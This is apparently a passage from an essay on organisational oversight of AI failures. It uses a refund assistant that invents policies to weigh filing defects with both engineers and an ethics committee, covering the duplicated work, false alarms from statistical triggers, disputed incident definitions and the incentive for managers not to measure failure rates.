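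Suppose the letter about the 60-day refund window arrives. The clerk opens a defect record, and the analysts' sample shows that the assistant invents 20,000 policies a month, about 14,000 of them because of missing pages. That cause affects more people than the limit of 1,000, so the committee gets one referral covering all those cases. The committee decides whether the assistant may keep answering policy questions during the repair and what the company should tell the customers it has misled. The engineers add the pages without waiting for that decision, and the committee can't close the defect record. A later letter about a rare misreading that affects a few dozen people goes only to the engineers. A complaint about a human name like "Sam" goes to the committee even if every answer was correct.

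### The costs of filing twice

There seems to be no published trial of double filing. Microsoft's extra review for Sensitive Uses is similar, but it sorts systems by use before release rather than failures afterwards.

The most obvious drawback is duplicated work. If 60 complaints arrive in a month and each defect record takes ten minutes, the clerks spend ten hours on them. If six complaints meet a trigger and each takes the committee four hours, it spends 24 of its 40 monthly hours on them. The engineers and the committee will also ask the product team many of the same questions. A shared record would help, but someone has to keep it up to date, and each office may still assume the other has told the customer.

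Statistical triggers raise false alarms. Suppose analysts check 100 answers for each of ten customer groups, and the true failure rate is 2% for all of them. Each group has about a 14% chance of showing four or more failures, at least double the average. There is about a 78% chance that at least one of the ten will do so, so the committee would get a false referral in most months. Checking 1,000 answers per group would almost eliminate the problem, but it would take 333 hours at two minutes an answer.

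People will also argue about whether a failure meets a trigger. Gomez and colleagues criticize both vague and overly precise legal definitions. A company can't apply the fundamental-rights part of the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident until someone lists the relevant obligations and decides what violates each one. California's frontier AI law uses thresholds that are easier to apply, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in property damage, but a refund assistant could mislead customers for years without coming close to them. Even when a threshold is precise, people can argue about which groups to compare. A manager who counts wheelchair users together with all other passengers can make the difference in rates disappear.

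The trigger for concealed knowledge has a worse side effect, because managers can avoid it by not measuring anything. It helps to let teams avoid a referral by disclosing what they find, so that a team that finds a 2% failure rate and promptly tells its customers would not be referred under that trigger. The company could also refer any system whose failure rate nobody has measured by a set date. This would give managers a reason to measure, though they would probably argue about the date.
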